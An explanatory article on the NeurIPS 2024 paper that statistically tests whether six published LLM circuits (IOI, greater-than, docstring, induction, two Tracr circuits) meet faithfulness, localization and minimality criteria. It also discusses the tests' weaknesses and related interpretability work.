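# Statistical tests of the circuit hypothesis by Shi, Blei and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024)

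## What a circuit is and what the paper set out to test

The circuit hypothesis is the claim that a large language model carries out each of its capabilities through a small subnetwork, or circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built statistical tests of whether six published circuits behave as this claim implies. A compiler had written two of the circuits into the model, and those two passed the strict tests. The other four, from trained models, passed some tests and failed others, but did far better than random subnetworks.

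The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Six of the eight authors were at Columbia University and one was at the University of Michigan. The eighth, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, was at the research organisation FAR AI. He had also co-written ACDC, a circuit-finding algorithm that supplied much of the material under test, so the scrutiny came partly from within the field. A first version appeared on 27 July 2024 at the ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability in Vienna, where it won third prize among 93 accepted papers. A preprint followed in October, and Shi and colleagues presented the paper that December in Vancouver at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

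### The model as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. The layers between input and output contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

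Circuit research relies on the description of this machinery in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Because the total is a plain sum, a head in layer 9 directly receives the outputs of all components in earlier layers, not just those in layer 8.

Shi and colleagues represent the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, plus input nodes for the tokens and output nodes for the logits. An edge connects two nodes wherever one's output feeds into the other. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and its graph has about 33,000 edges when each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. A circuit is a subgraph that keeps the input and output nodes and some of the edges, and its complement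 is the rest of the graph.

The choice of nodes is a convention. Earlier work on vision models used individual features as nodes. A finer graph could have a different circuit for the same behaviour.

A circuit is always a circuit for some task, and a task here has two parts: a dataset of inputs with their correct answers, and a score that measures how well an output fits the answer. The running example comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences, for example "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", then looked at which two digits it predicted next. A sensible model prefers 33 and above. Writing $YY$ for the start year's last two digits and $p_y$ for the probability of continuing with $y$, the score is

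$$\sum_{y>YY} p_y - \sum_{y\le YY} p_y,$$

which runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817.

### Running a circuit by itself

Running a subgraph requires values for the edges it leaves out. If a head normally sums the outputs of eighty earlier components and the circuit keeps three of those edges, the other seventy-seven inputs still need values. Supplying them is called ablation, and the choice of values affects the result.

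Zero ablation sets the missing inputs to zero. It is simple, but in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) objected that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may depend on a signal's average level even where its variation is irrelevant to the task. They replaced each missing input with its average over a set of similar sentences.

Token-replacement patching, which Shi and colleagues call Symmetric Token Replacement, takes the missing values from a real run of the model on a slightly altered input. Their illustration is a sentence about a war that lasted from 1973 to 19-something:

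1. Change the key token, so that 1973 becomes 1901. The sentence still makes sense, but the requirement that the answer exceed 73 has gone.
2. Run the full model on the altered sentence and store every component's output.
3. Run the circuit on the original sentence. Edges inside the circuit carry live values, and every removed edge carries its stored value from the 1901 run.

(The year 1973 is only an illustration. Hanna and colleagues used the twelfth to eighteenth centuries, since GPT-2 tends to read a twentieth-century year as one token, which leaves no final two digits to predict.)

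The stored values are realistic, but they can bias the model. Hanna and colleagues point out that a component that normally favours years above 73 will favour every year above 01 when fed with 01, pushing the model towards wrong answers. When they ran the complement of their circuit, with the circuit's own components receiving the 01 sentences, the score fell to −0.366, meaning that the model put more weight on invalid years than on valid ones.

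Once a circuit can run, one can ask how closely it matches the model. Shi and colleagues call this faithfulness. For a model $M$, a circuit $C$ and a task $\tau$ with dataset $\mathcal D$ and score $s$, one version is

$$F_\tau(M,C)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,\big|s(M(x),y)-s(C(x),y)\big|^k,\qquad k\in\{1,2\}.$$

Faithfulness is the gap between the model's score and the circuit's score on the same example, raised to the power $k$ and averaged over the dataset. If the model scores 0.84 on a sentence and the circuit 0.72, that sentence contributes 0.12 with $k=1$ and 0.0144 with $k=2$. Despite the metric's name, a lower value means a more faithful circuit. A circuit that does the task *better* than the model is also less faithful, because the aim is to copy the model, including its mistakes.

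### The six circuits

| Circuit | Model | Task | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr reversal | Compiled transformer | Reverse a sequence | 0, 3, 2, 1 → 1, 2, 3, 0 | Distance from the correct output |
| Tracr proportion | Compiled transformer | At each position, give the share of tokens so far that are "x" | a, x, b, x → 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 | Distance from the correct output |
| Induction | 2-layer, attention only | Continue a pattern seen earlier in the text | "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" → "ley" | Log probability of the correct token |
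| Indirect object identification (IOI) | GPT-2 small | Name the person who receives something | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Complete a later year | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → 33 or above | Probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones |
| Docstring | 4-layer, attention only | Name the next argument in a Python function's documentation | Arguments load, size, files, last, with the first two already described → "files" | Logit of the correct name minus the highest logit among the others |

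The first two circuits are synthetic. They were made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The true circuit is therefore known in advance, and if a test rejected it, that would be reason to doubt the test. The other four circuits were discovered in models that learned their behaviour in training. The most basic of these behaviours is induction, which means predicting B after the sequence A B … A. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that attention heads that do this play a large part in how models of all sizes learn from their context.

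All six circuits were benchmarks in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACDC, and Shi and colleagues reused its experimental configuration. They were therefore often testing Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge encoding of a circuit that someone else had described more loosely. The IOI circuit, for example, was originally described as a set of heads in functional groups. Wherever the original diagram has an arrow between two groups, the encoding connects every member of the first to every member of the second, for a total of 1,041 edges. The greater-than circuit, at 262 edges, deliberately simplifies Hanna and colleagues' version. The Tracr circuits have 10 and 15 edges.

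The docstring circuit is the strangest case. Its discoverers had proposed the connections but lacked the software to test them, so Conmy and colleagues reconstructed 37 edges from the written description. The reconstructed circuit had an average logit difference of −1.6, which means that on average it gave a wrong argument name a higher logit than the right one. The full model's average was 0.48. This matters when interpreting any test the circuit passes.

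### How researchers judged circuits before

Wang and colleagues had checked their own circuit more thoroughly than other researchers had checked theirs. Their IOI circuit has 26 attention heads that find the names in the sentence, suppress the repeated one and copy out the other. They judged it by three criteria, each based on $F(C)$, the circuit's average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.

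Faithfulness was the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$. The gap was 0.46 and the full model scored 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Because this measure compares two averages, a circuit that scores too high on half the sentences and too low on the other half can have a gap of zero. Shi and colleagues use a stricter measure that averages the size of the gap on each sentence, so these errors don't cancel.

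A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the job. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits the other mechanism. The test for completeness is to remove the same set of components $K$ from both the circuit and the model and check whether $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ stays small. This matters in practice because GPT-2 small has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy out the name, others took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Random choices of $K$ revealed no problem, but a greedy search for the worst $K$ found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of their own criterion.

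Minimality is the reverse requirement, that every component is needed. For each head $v$, they looked for a set $K$ such that removing $v$ in addition to $K$ makes a difference, measured by $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$. Every head had some effect, but the test was lenient, since it counted effects as small as about 1% of the model's logit difference.

These checks were unusually thorough for the field, but there was no standard for judging whether a number was large or small. For example, it is unclear whether a gap of 0.46 is good, since a cruder circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison, without the backup heads, had a gap of only 0.1. Completeness and minimality also require searching through subsets of the circuit, and there are too many subsets to try them all.

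ACDC made the accuracy of published circuits matter more, because it was tested against them. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries replacing the value carried by each incoming edge with the value from a corrupted input, and measures how much further the output probabilities move from the full model's. If the increase is less than a chosen threshold $\tau$, it removes the edge permanently. To test the algorithm, Conmy and colleagues counted how many edges of the known circuits it recovered and how many extra ones it included. They acknowledged that this ground truth was "not 100% reliable", because people had found the circuits by hand and had probably included superfluous edges and missed important ones.

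Later writers have not always kept the caveat. The overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits for IOI and greater-than, which overstates the original results. In its main IOI run, ACDC recovered nine of the 26 heads and no incorrect ones. In greater-than, it picked out 68 edges that the earlier manual work had also found. IOI in GPT-2 small remains a standard testbed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, used it to study why the model gets some prompts wrong.

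Shi and colleagues tested six circuits, five of which had served as ground truth for ACDC. No edge-level circuit had been published for the sixth, induction, and the one they tested is ACDC's own output.

### From criteria to statistical tests

Shi and colleagues start from three properties that an ideal circuit would have. Mechanism preservation requires that the circuit alone perform the task as well as the full model does. Mechanism localization requires that the circuit hold everything critical to the task, so that knocking it out, which means running only the complement, destroys the ability. Minimality requires that the circuit contain no redundant edges. These properties clearly draw on the work of Wang and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues also try to determine how much deviation from each property chance alone would explain.

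A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement that the tester assumes is true until the data make it implausible, such as "this coin is fair". Suppose 20 tosses give 17 heads. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided in either direction, which is about 0.003. It is not the probability that the coin is fair. The tester fixes a significance level in advance, 0.05 in this paper, and rejects the null if the p-value falls below it. When the null is true, this rule rejects it at most 5% of the time.

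If the p-value stays above the level, the tester retains the null, but this doesn't show that the null is true. For example, a two-headed coin tossed five times lands heads every time, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. A tester using the 0.05 level would retain the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because five tosses are too few to reject it.

In the three strict tests, the null hypotheses are favorable to the circuit. They state that the circuit and the model perform equally well, that the complement's performance is unrelated to the model's, and that no edge is superfluous. A circuit passes each test if the null is not rejected, which is more likely when there is little data. In the two comparisons with random circuits, the null is unfavorable to the circuit, so the circuit passes only if the null is rejected.

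## Testing a circuit against the ideal: equivalence, independence and minimality

Each of the three strict tests takes one ideal property as its null hypothesis. The equivalence test checks mechanism preservation, the independence test checks mechanism localization, and the minimality test checks minimality. In the results below, "pass" means that Shi and colleagues did not reject the null hypothesis.

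| Test | Tracr reversal | Tracr proportion | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (share of inputs on which the circuit beats the model) | Pass (no test run) | Pass (no test run) | Fail (3%) | Fail (24%) | Fail (7%) | Fail (10%) |
| Independence (p-value) | Pass (1.000) | Pass (1.000) | Pass (0.669) | Fail (0.01) | Fail (0.000) | Fail (0.01) |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |

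The original table's caption wrongly gives the opposite key, in which a tick marks a rejected null. By that key, the compiled circuits would have failed all three tests. In the appendix, however, the researchers count retaining the null as passing, and the p-values they list there fit that reading. The published NeurIPS version still has the wrong caption.

### Equivalence

If a circuit reproduces the model's mechanism, neither should be systematically better at the task. For each input, the tester subtracts the model's score from the circuit's:

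$$\Delta(x,y)=s(C(x),y)-s(M(x),y).$$

The circuit wins wherever $\Delta>0$. The null hypothesis is that it wins about half the time:

$$H_0:\ \Big|\,\mathbb P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\,\Big|<\epsilon .$$

Shi and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the null holds if the true win rate is between 40% and 60%. The test statistic $t$ is the distance between the observed win rate and one half. To get the p-value, they ask how often a distance at least that large would arise if the true win rate were at the edge of the permitted range:

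$$p=\sum_{k:\,|k/n-1/2|\,\ge\, t}\binom nk\,0.6^k\,0.4^{\,n-k}.$$

The IOI circuit won on 24% of inputs, a distance of 0.26 from one half. If we assume for illustration that there were 100 inputs, the p-value is the probability of 24 or fewer wins plus the probability of 76 or more. This is about 0.0006, far below 0.05, so the circuit fails. Any count from 32 to 68 would have passed. With only ten inputs, two wins would give a p-value of about 0.18, and the circuit would pass despite a lower win rate.

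The other three discovered circuits did worse than IOI, so all four failed. The induction dataset has 40 sequences of 300 tokens, so the 3% for induction could be a single win in 40 (2.5%, rounded up).

The equivalence test measures how often a circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every input therefore fails, while one that scores 0.1 above it on half the inputs and 3 below it on the other half passes. Shi and colleagues conclude from the win rates that every discovered circuit except IOI is "much worse" than the model, but the win rates show only that these circuits consistently score below the model. That would be expected even if removing most of the network lowered performance only slightly on each input.

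Ties cause a different problem. An exact copy of the model never strictly wins, so its win rate is 0%, as far from one half as possible. By the formula above, the null is therefore false for a perfect circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test, known as a sign test, can't be applied to the Tracr circuits, which perform identically to the model by design. They still report both circuits as passing, but these passes follow from how the circuits were built. Ties in a sign test are usually discarded, which here would leave no data.

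### Independence

The second test runs the complement, which should be unable to do the task if the circuit does all the work. Shi and colleagues therefore take as their null hypothesis that its scores are statistically independent of the model's:

$$H_0:\ s(\bar C(X),Y)\ \perp\!\!\!\perp\ s(M(X),Y).$$

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still be related along a curve. To detect relationships of any shape, they use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For every pair of inputs, the tester computes how similar the complement's two scores are and how similar the model's two scores are. A kernel function turns each difference into a similarity, with a bandwidth setting that determines how close two scores must be to count as similar. HSIC is large when pairs that are alike in one set of scores tend to be alike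 in the other. The usual estimate from $n$ inputs is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac1{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ and $L$ are the two tables of similarities and $H$ is a matrix that centres them.

An HSIC value means little by itself, so the tester compares it with values from shuffled data:

1. Compute HSIC from the real pairs of scores.
2. Shuffle the model's scores, so that each complement score is paired with the model's score on a random input. This destroys any relationship.
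3. Recompute HSIC, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the real data.

Induction passed the independence test because about 67% of shuffles gave a higher HSIC than the real pairing. IOI and docstring failed because only 1% of shuffles did. The reported HSIC values can't be compared across circuits, since they are rounded and depend on the spread of the scores, the bandwidth and the number of inputs. For example, all three of these circuits have a reported HSIC of 0.001, while greater-than, which failed most clearly, has 0.000.

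The number of inputs also affects whether a circuit passes. If each induction sequence supplies one pair of scores, the independence test had only 40 pairs from which to detect a relationship. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests retain a false null (a Type II error). One could estimate this rate by deleting an essential part of a good circuit and counting how often the test rejects the null. Without such a check, the induction circuit's pass is weak evidence that its complement can no longer perform the task.

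Even with unlimited data, a circuit's complement can pass the independence test and still do the task, because a constant score is independent of everything. If the complement of the IOI circuit had a logit difference of exactly 3 on every sentence, it would pass while favouring the right name every time.

The reverse error is also possible. A complement for the greater-than task might ignore the start year and spread its probability evenly over the endings 02 to 99. It would score about 0.82 under the task's scoring rule for a start year ending in 10 and about −0.82 for one ending in 90, because fewer endings are valid after a later year. If the full model's score also varies with the start year, the two sets of scores are dependent, even though the complement contains no task-relevant information. Shi and colleagues interpret a failure of the test as proof that some such information remains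 after the knockout, but this example shows that the inference doesn't always hold.

The Tracr passes are weak evidence here too. A compiled model that is right on every input always has the same score, a distance of zero from the correct output, so any circuit in that model would pass, including a wrong one. A constant score gives the reported p-values of 1.000 if ties count towards the p-value. The procedure in the appendix counts only strictly higher values, which would give a p-value of 0 and a failure, so anyone reimplementing the test should include ties.

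### Minimality

The third test looks for edges that the circuit doesn't need. The effect of removing an edge $e$ is the average change in the circuit's score:

$$\delta(e,C)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,\big|s(C(x),y)-s(C_{-e}(x),y)\big| .$$

Almost any removal changes the score slightly, so the tester needs to know how large an effect an unnecessary edge would have. ACDC leaves this to the user, who chooses a threshold. Shi and colleagues instead estimate it by adding edges that are probably useless:

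1. Take a random walk through the model from an input node to the output, and add this path to the circuit. The result is an inflated circuit, with at least one new edge.
2. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it, and record the change in score.
3. Repeat with new random paths. Shi and colleagues drew 10,000 such reference edges for IOI and greater-than, and 1,000 for each of the other circuits.
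4. Count how many reference edges have a smaller effect than the edge under test.

Writing $C^I$ for an inflated circuit and $e^I$ for the new edge removed from it, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \mathbb P\big(\delta(e,C)>\delta(e^I,C^I)\big)>0.9 .$$

The null hypothesis is that the edge matters more than 90% of randomly added edges do. If it is rejected, the edge counts as unnecessary, and a single unnecessary edge makes the whole circuit fail the minimality test.

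Testing many edges creates many chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance level by the number of edges tested. In a circuit of 50 edges, each edge is tested at 0.05/50 = 0.001. An edge exactly at the 90% boundary would beat 900 of 1,000 reference edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The probability of it beating so few edges drops below 0.001 at about three standard deviations under 900, so the tester calls an edge unnecessary if it beats fewer than roughly 870 of the 1,000. An edge that beats 880 is not called unnecessary, even though it falls short of 90%. Using more reference edges can bring the cut-off closer to 90%. For a circuit of about 1,000 edges and 10,000 references, it is roughly 8,880, or 88.8%.

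This is the only strict test for which the compiled circuits provide a real check. All their edges stood out from the reference edges, as they should. So did all the edges of the induction circuit, but the IOI and greater-than circuits each had edges that did not.

The result depends on the assumption that the added paths are useless. If the circuit omits something the model uses, a random path may restore part of it, and removing an edge from that path will have a large effect. Edges that the circuit needs may then look unnecessary by comparison. If removing edges from the added paths has almost no effect, a circuit edge can have a larger effect than nearly all of them while still contributing very little. Shi and colleagues report that this happened with docstring, where the effects of removing the added edges were all close to zero.

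#### The contradictory docstring result

According to the main text and the results table, the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. In the appendix, however, Shi and colleagues write that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of docstring's edges differ significantly from the reference edges. Both statements are also in the NeurIPS version.

One of the two statements may be left over from earlier results. According to the notes to blei-lab's *Circuitry*, the software package released with the paper, some results changed between the workshop and NeurIPS versions after the researchers rewrote the code and changed how they counted edges. The notes don't mention docstring, however. The package includes a command for rerunning the test, but until someone does so, the docstring result is best treated as unknown.

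#### How many edges could go

A failed minimality test shows only that at least one edge is unnecessary. To find out how many edges could be removed, Shi and colleagues removed them cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest individual effects, and tracked faithfulness. They could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit while keeping the same faithfulness. By Conmy and colleagues' edge counts, that is around 130 and 200 edges respectively. They could also remove a small share of the docstring edges.

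The IOI result is partly due to the encoding, which connects whole groups of heads to each other and so would be expected to include some unnecessary edges. The result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' evidence that every *head* in the circuit has some effect. The greater-than result is harder to explain, because that circuit was already a simplified version and still had twice as many edges as it needed to reach the same faithfulness.

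The IOI curve also rose and fell as edges were removed. Shi and colleagues mention the negative name mover heads as an example of the complexity behind this. These heads lower the logit of the correct name, so removing their connections can offset the loss of helpful ones.

### Redundant edges and stronger kinds of minimality

Testing edges one at a time gives misleading results when some edges can compensate for the loss of others. If a circuit contains two copies of a mechanism, removing any single edge disables one copy, but the other still works. Each edge then appears unnecessary, even though removing them all destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion avoids this problem by first disabling one copy, which makes each component of the other essential. The edge test does not do this, so some of the IOI edges that fail it may belong to the backup heads. An explanation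 of how the model works should arguably include those edges.

The opposite error occurs when two edges cancel each other out. Removing only one changes the output, so both look essential, but removing both leaves the output unchanged.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate four notions of minimality that differ in how they handle such cases. Their example is a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The network combines the components by exclusive or (XOR, written $\oplus$), under which two identical values cancel. The components are

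$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0 .$$

The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the network's output is always $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Notion, from weakest to strongest | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4,v_5$ |
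| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | $v_1$ |

Testing the circuit $v_1,v_2,v_3$ by removing one component at a time can be misleading. Removing $v_2$ changes the output to $x_1\oplus x_2$, which is wrong, and the same happens when $v_3$ is removed. But removing both leaves $v_1$, which gives the right answer by itself. In the circuit $v_2,v_4$, neither component can be removed because neither works alone, but the circuit is still twice the size of the smallest faithful one.

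Shi and colleagues' test is closest to local minimality, because it removes edges one at a time and requires each to matter. It is weaker in that it measures changes in the circuit's own score without checking that the circuit works, whereas all four of Hadad and colleagues' definitions apply only to faithful circuits. A circuit that does the task badly can therefore pass. The docstring circuit is an example, if its pass is correct, because on average it scores a wrong argument name higher than the right one.

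Stronger guarantees require more computation or additional assumptions. Hadad and colleagues analyse a greedy search that, like ACDC, starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time. They prove that repeating such passes until no single component can be removed yields a locally minimal circuit, though the computation can grow with the square of the network's size. A single pass yields a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The uneven IOI curve suggests that ordinary faithfulness scores for language models may not meet this condition. Hadad and colleagues ensure monotonicity by requiring the circuit to match the model across whole continuous ranges of inputs and substitute values, which they check with formal verification software. They have done this only for small image-recognition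 networks, and certifying robustness to input changes alone took about 50 minutes per circuit on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, compared with a quarter of a second for a search that relied on sampled inputs.

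## Testing a circuit against random circuits

The strict tests show that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal, but not whether they are better than an arbitrary set of edges. Shi and colleagues therefore added two flexible tests, sufficiency and partial necessity, which compare the candidate circuit with random circuits from the same model. The tester can make these tests easier or harder by changing the size of the random circuits and the share of them that the candidate must beat.

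### Drawing random circuits

Edges picked one by one would make poor rivals, because many of them would lead nowhere. An edge into an attention head has no effect if the circuit contains no edge out of that head. Shi and colleagues instead build random circuits from complete paths:

1. Start with an empty circuit.
2. Take a random walk through the graph from an input node to the output, and add all its edges.
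3. Repeat until the circuit has at least the chosen number of edges.

Shi, Blei and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each test, using random walks from input to output. Every edge therefore lies on some route between the two, but the walks don't cover the model evenly. In GPT-2 small, a component feeds all components in later layers, so a walk can skip many layers in one step. If every possible next component is equally likely, a walk has about an 86% chance of passing through one of the 12 heads in the last layer, but only about an 8% chance for the 12 in the first. The random circuits would then be concentrated near the output, unlike a candidate with important edges in early layers. The random controls in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) avoid this problem by matching the original circuit's layers as well as its size.

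### Sufficiency

The sufficiency test asks whether the candidate $C$ is more faithful to the model $M$ than at least 90% of random circuits $C^r$. Since a lower faithfulness score means a closer match, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \mathbb P\big(F_\tau(M,C)<F_\tau(M,C^r)\big)\le 0.9 .$$

The candidate passes if the tester rejects the null hypothesis. If the candidate's true win rate were exactly 90%, it would beat 95 or more of 100 random circuits with probability 0.058, and 96 or more with probability 0.024. So it needs at least 96 wins to pass at the 0.05 level.

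Even a circuit that is truly more faithful than 95% of random circuits would reach the threshold of 96 wins only about 44% of the time. Drawing more random circuits would improve its chances. With fewer than 29, a circuit could not pass even by beating all of them. The p-value accounts only for the randomness in drawing circuits, not for the slight differences in faithfulness scores that a different sample of sentences would produce.

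| Comparison | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: size of the random circuits beaten, as a share of the model | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Knockout, against random circuits from the complement | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Knockout, against random circuits from the whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The greater-than and IOI results are the paper's best evidence for the circuit hypothesis. The greater-than circuit, with 262 edges, approximated GPT-2 small better than random circuits with about 30,000 edges, 90% of the model's total. If the missing 10% were spread evenly, a random circuit of that size would lack about 26 of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 104 of the IOI circuit's 1,041. Losing these edges apparently did more harm than the tens of thousands of other edges could offset.

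A circuit can pass without being sufficient for the task in the ordinary sense, because the test only compares it with random circuits. The docstring circuit beat random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, even though it tends to rank a wrong argument name above the correct one.

### When the random circuit contains the candidate

As random circuits grow, more of them contain every edge of the candidate. Shi and colleagues expect a random circuit that contains the candidate to be about as faithful as the candidate, so requiring the candidate to be more faithful would be unreasonable. At full size, the random circuit is the whole model, and no candidate can be more faithful than that.

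They use this to limit the required win rate, which should be at most $1-\eta$ if a fraction $\eta$ of random circuits contain the candidate. Suppose that 20% of random circuits contain the candidate, and that it loses to these and beats all the others. Its true win rate is then 80%, which is also the limit. If the tester requires 80%, the null hypothesis is true and the candidate passes less than 5% of the time, so the tester has to set the required rate well below the limit. At 70%, for example, the candidate would need at least 78 wins out of 100 and would get them about 74% of the time.

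By the same reasoning, if the circuit hypothesis holds, the probability that a random circuit is as faithful as the candidate should equal the probability that it contains the candidate. The researchers compared these probabilities across all sizes and found broadly similar curves. The induction and docstring circuits did about equally well against random circuits, but they differed in how likely a random circuit was to contain them. The researchers conclude that induction is closer to the ideal.

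However, containment is an imperfect guide when a candidate has unnecessary edges. About half the greater-than circuit's edges can be removed without loss of faithfulness, so a random circuit could include all the edges that matter without containing the whole candidate. Adding edges can also make a circuit less faithful, as the uneven IOI curve in the minimality experiments suggests.

The sizes in the table don't rank the circuits either. If a random circuit kept each edge independently with probability 0.9, it would contain all 37 docstring edges about 2% of the time, but all 262 greater-than edges only about once in a trillion draws. Random circuits therefore begin to contain a candidate at much smaller sizes if it has few edges and comes from a small model. This helps explain how the induction circuit could beat only the 30% random circuits and still be the discovered circuit that the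 researchers judged closest to the ideal.

Mixing circuits of different sizes can reverse a comparison. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often pairs of defensible analyses led to different claims about a circuit. Across all sizes, discovered circuits gave conflicting claims more often than random ones, 73% of the time compared with 68%. But random sets of more than 1,000 edges touched all 156 components of the model, so they all led to the same claim. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones conflicted less often, 27% of the time compared with 42%.

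### Partial necessity

The second flexible test is a weaker version of the independence test. Removing the candidate need not destroy all trace of the ability, but it should do more damage than removing a random circuit. Writing $\bar C$ and $\bar C^r$ for what remains after each knockout, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \mathbb P\big(F_\tau(M,\bar C)>F_\tau(M,\bar C^r)\big)\le 0.9 ,$$

and the candidate again needs at least 96 wins out of 100. Damage here means any departure from the model's normal scores, even an improvement.

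Shi and colleagues used two kinds of random circuit, both the same size as the candidate. In the easier comparison, they drew the random circuits only from edges outside the candidate (its complement), so removing one leaves the candidate intact. All four discovered circuits passed, which shows that their edges matter more to the task than an equal number of edges from elsewhere.

The harder comparison draws random circuits from the whole model, so they may include some of the candidate circuit's edges. The induction, IOI and greater-than circuits passed, but the docstring circuit failed, possibly because its model has only four layers. In such a small graph, a random circuit is more likely to include one or two important edges, and removing those may do as much damage as removing the whole candidate.

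#### Removing everything did less damage

Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random circuits to find the size at which knocking one out did more damage than knocking out the candidate. They found no such size for IOI or greater-than. Under token-replacement patching, knocking out even the entire model did less damage than knocking out the candidate. Under zero ablation, by contrast, the damage from knocking out the candidate was less unusual when the random circuits were larger.

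How each knockout works helps explain the result. When token replacement removes the whole model, every edge carries its stored value from the altered sentence, so the output is the model's normal answer to that sentence. For IOI, the altered sentence uses names other than "Mary" and "John", so the logit difference between those two names should be close to zero.

When the knockout removes only the circuit, stored signals mix with live ones, which can push the model towards wrong answers. When Hanna and colleagues knocked out their greater-than circuit, the average score fell by about 1.18. A model that did not use the start year and spread its probability evenly over the possible endings would average about zero, a drop of 0.82. Knocking out the circuit therefore moves the model further from its normal behaviour than removing all information about the start year would.

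Shi and colleagues consider another explanation, that every edge in the candidate is essential, so removing a few does as much damage as removing all. Their minimality results count against this, since many edges in these two circuits are unnecessary. This explanation also wouldn't account for why removing all the edges does *less* damage.

Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone cannot establish a circuit's quality, particularly under token replacement, where it is sensitive to artefacts of the dataset. Passing the knockout test is therefore weaker evidence for the IOI and greater-than circuits. Knocking out either circuit still does more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size, but the amount of damage does not measure how much of the mechanism the circuit contains.

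### Random weights instead of random edges

Both flexible tests keep the model fixed and vary the edges. Researchers found the candidate circuits by searching for edges that affect the task, whereas the random circuits were drawn without a search. Such a search might find edges that beat random ones even in a network with no real mechanism for the task, and neither test checks for this.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, are concerned with this kind of false discovery. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues call Shi and colleagues' tests the "closest existing operationalization" of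 what they advocate, but they want a different comparison:

1. Run the interpretability method on the trained network and record how well the resulting explanation fits.
2. Randomize the network's weights, run the *same method* again, and record the fit.
3. Repeat step 2 for $B$ random networks.
4. Compute $p=(1+b)/(B+1)$, where $b$ is the number of random networks whose explanation fits at least as well as the original.

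Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the significance level for any $B$. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough for significance at 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. On a grammar task, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. Méloux and colleagues did not run the test on circuits.

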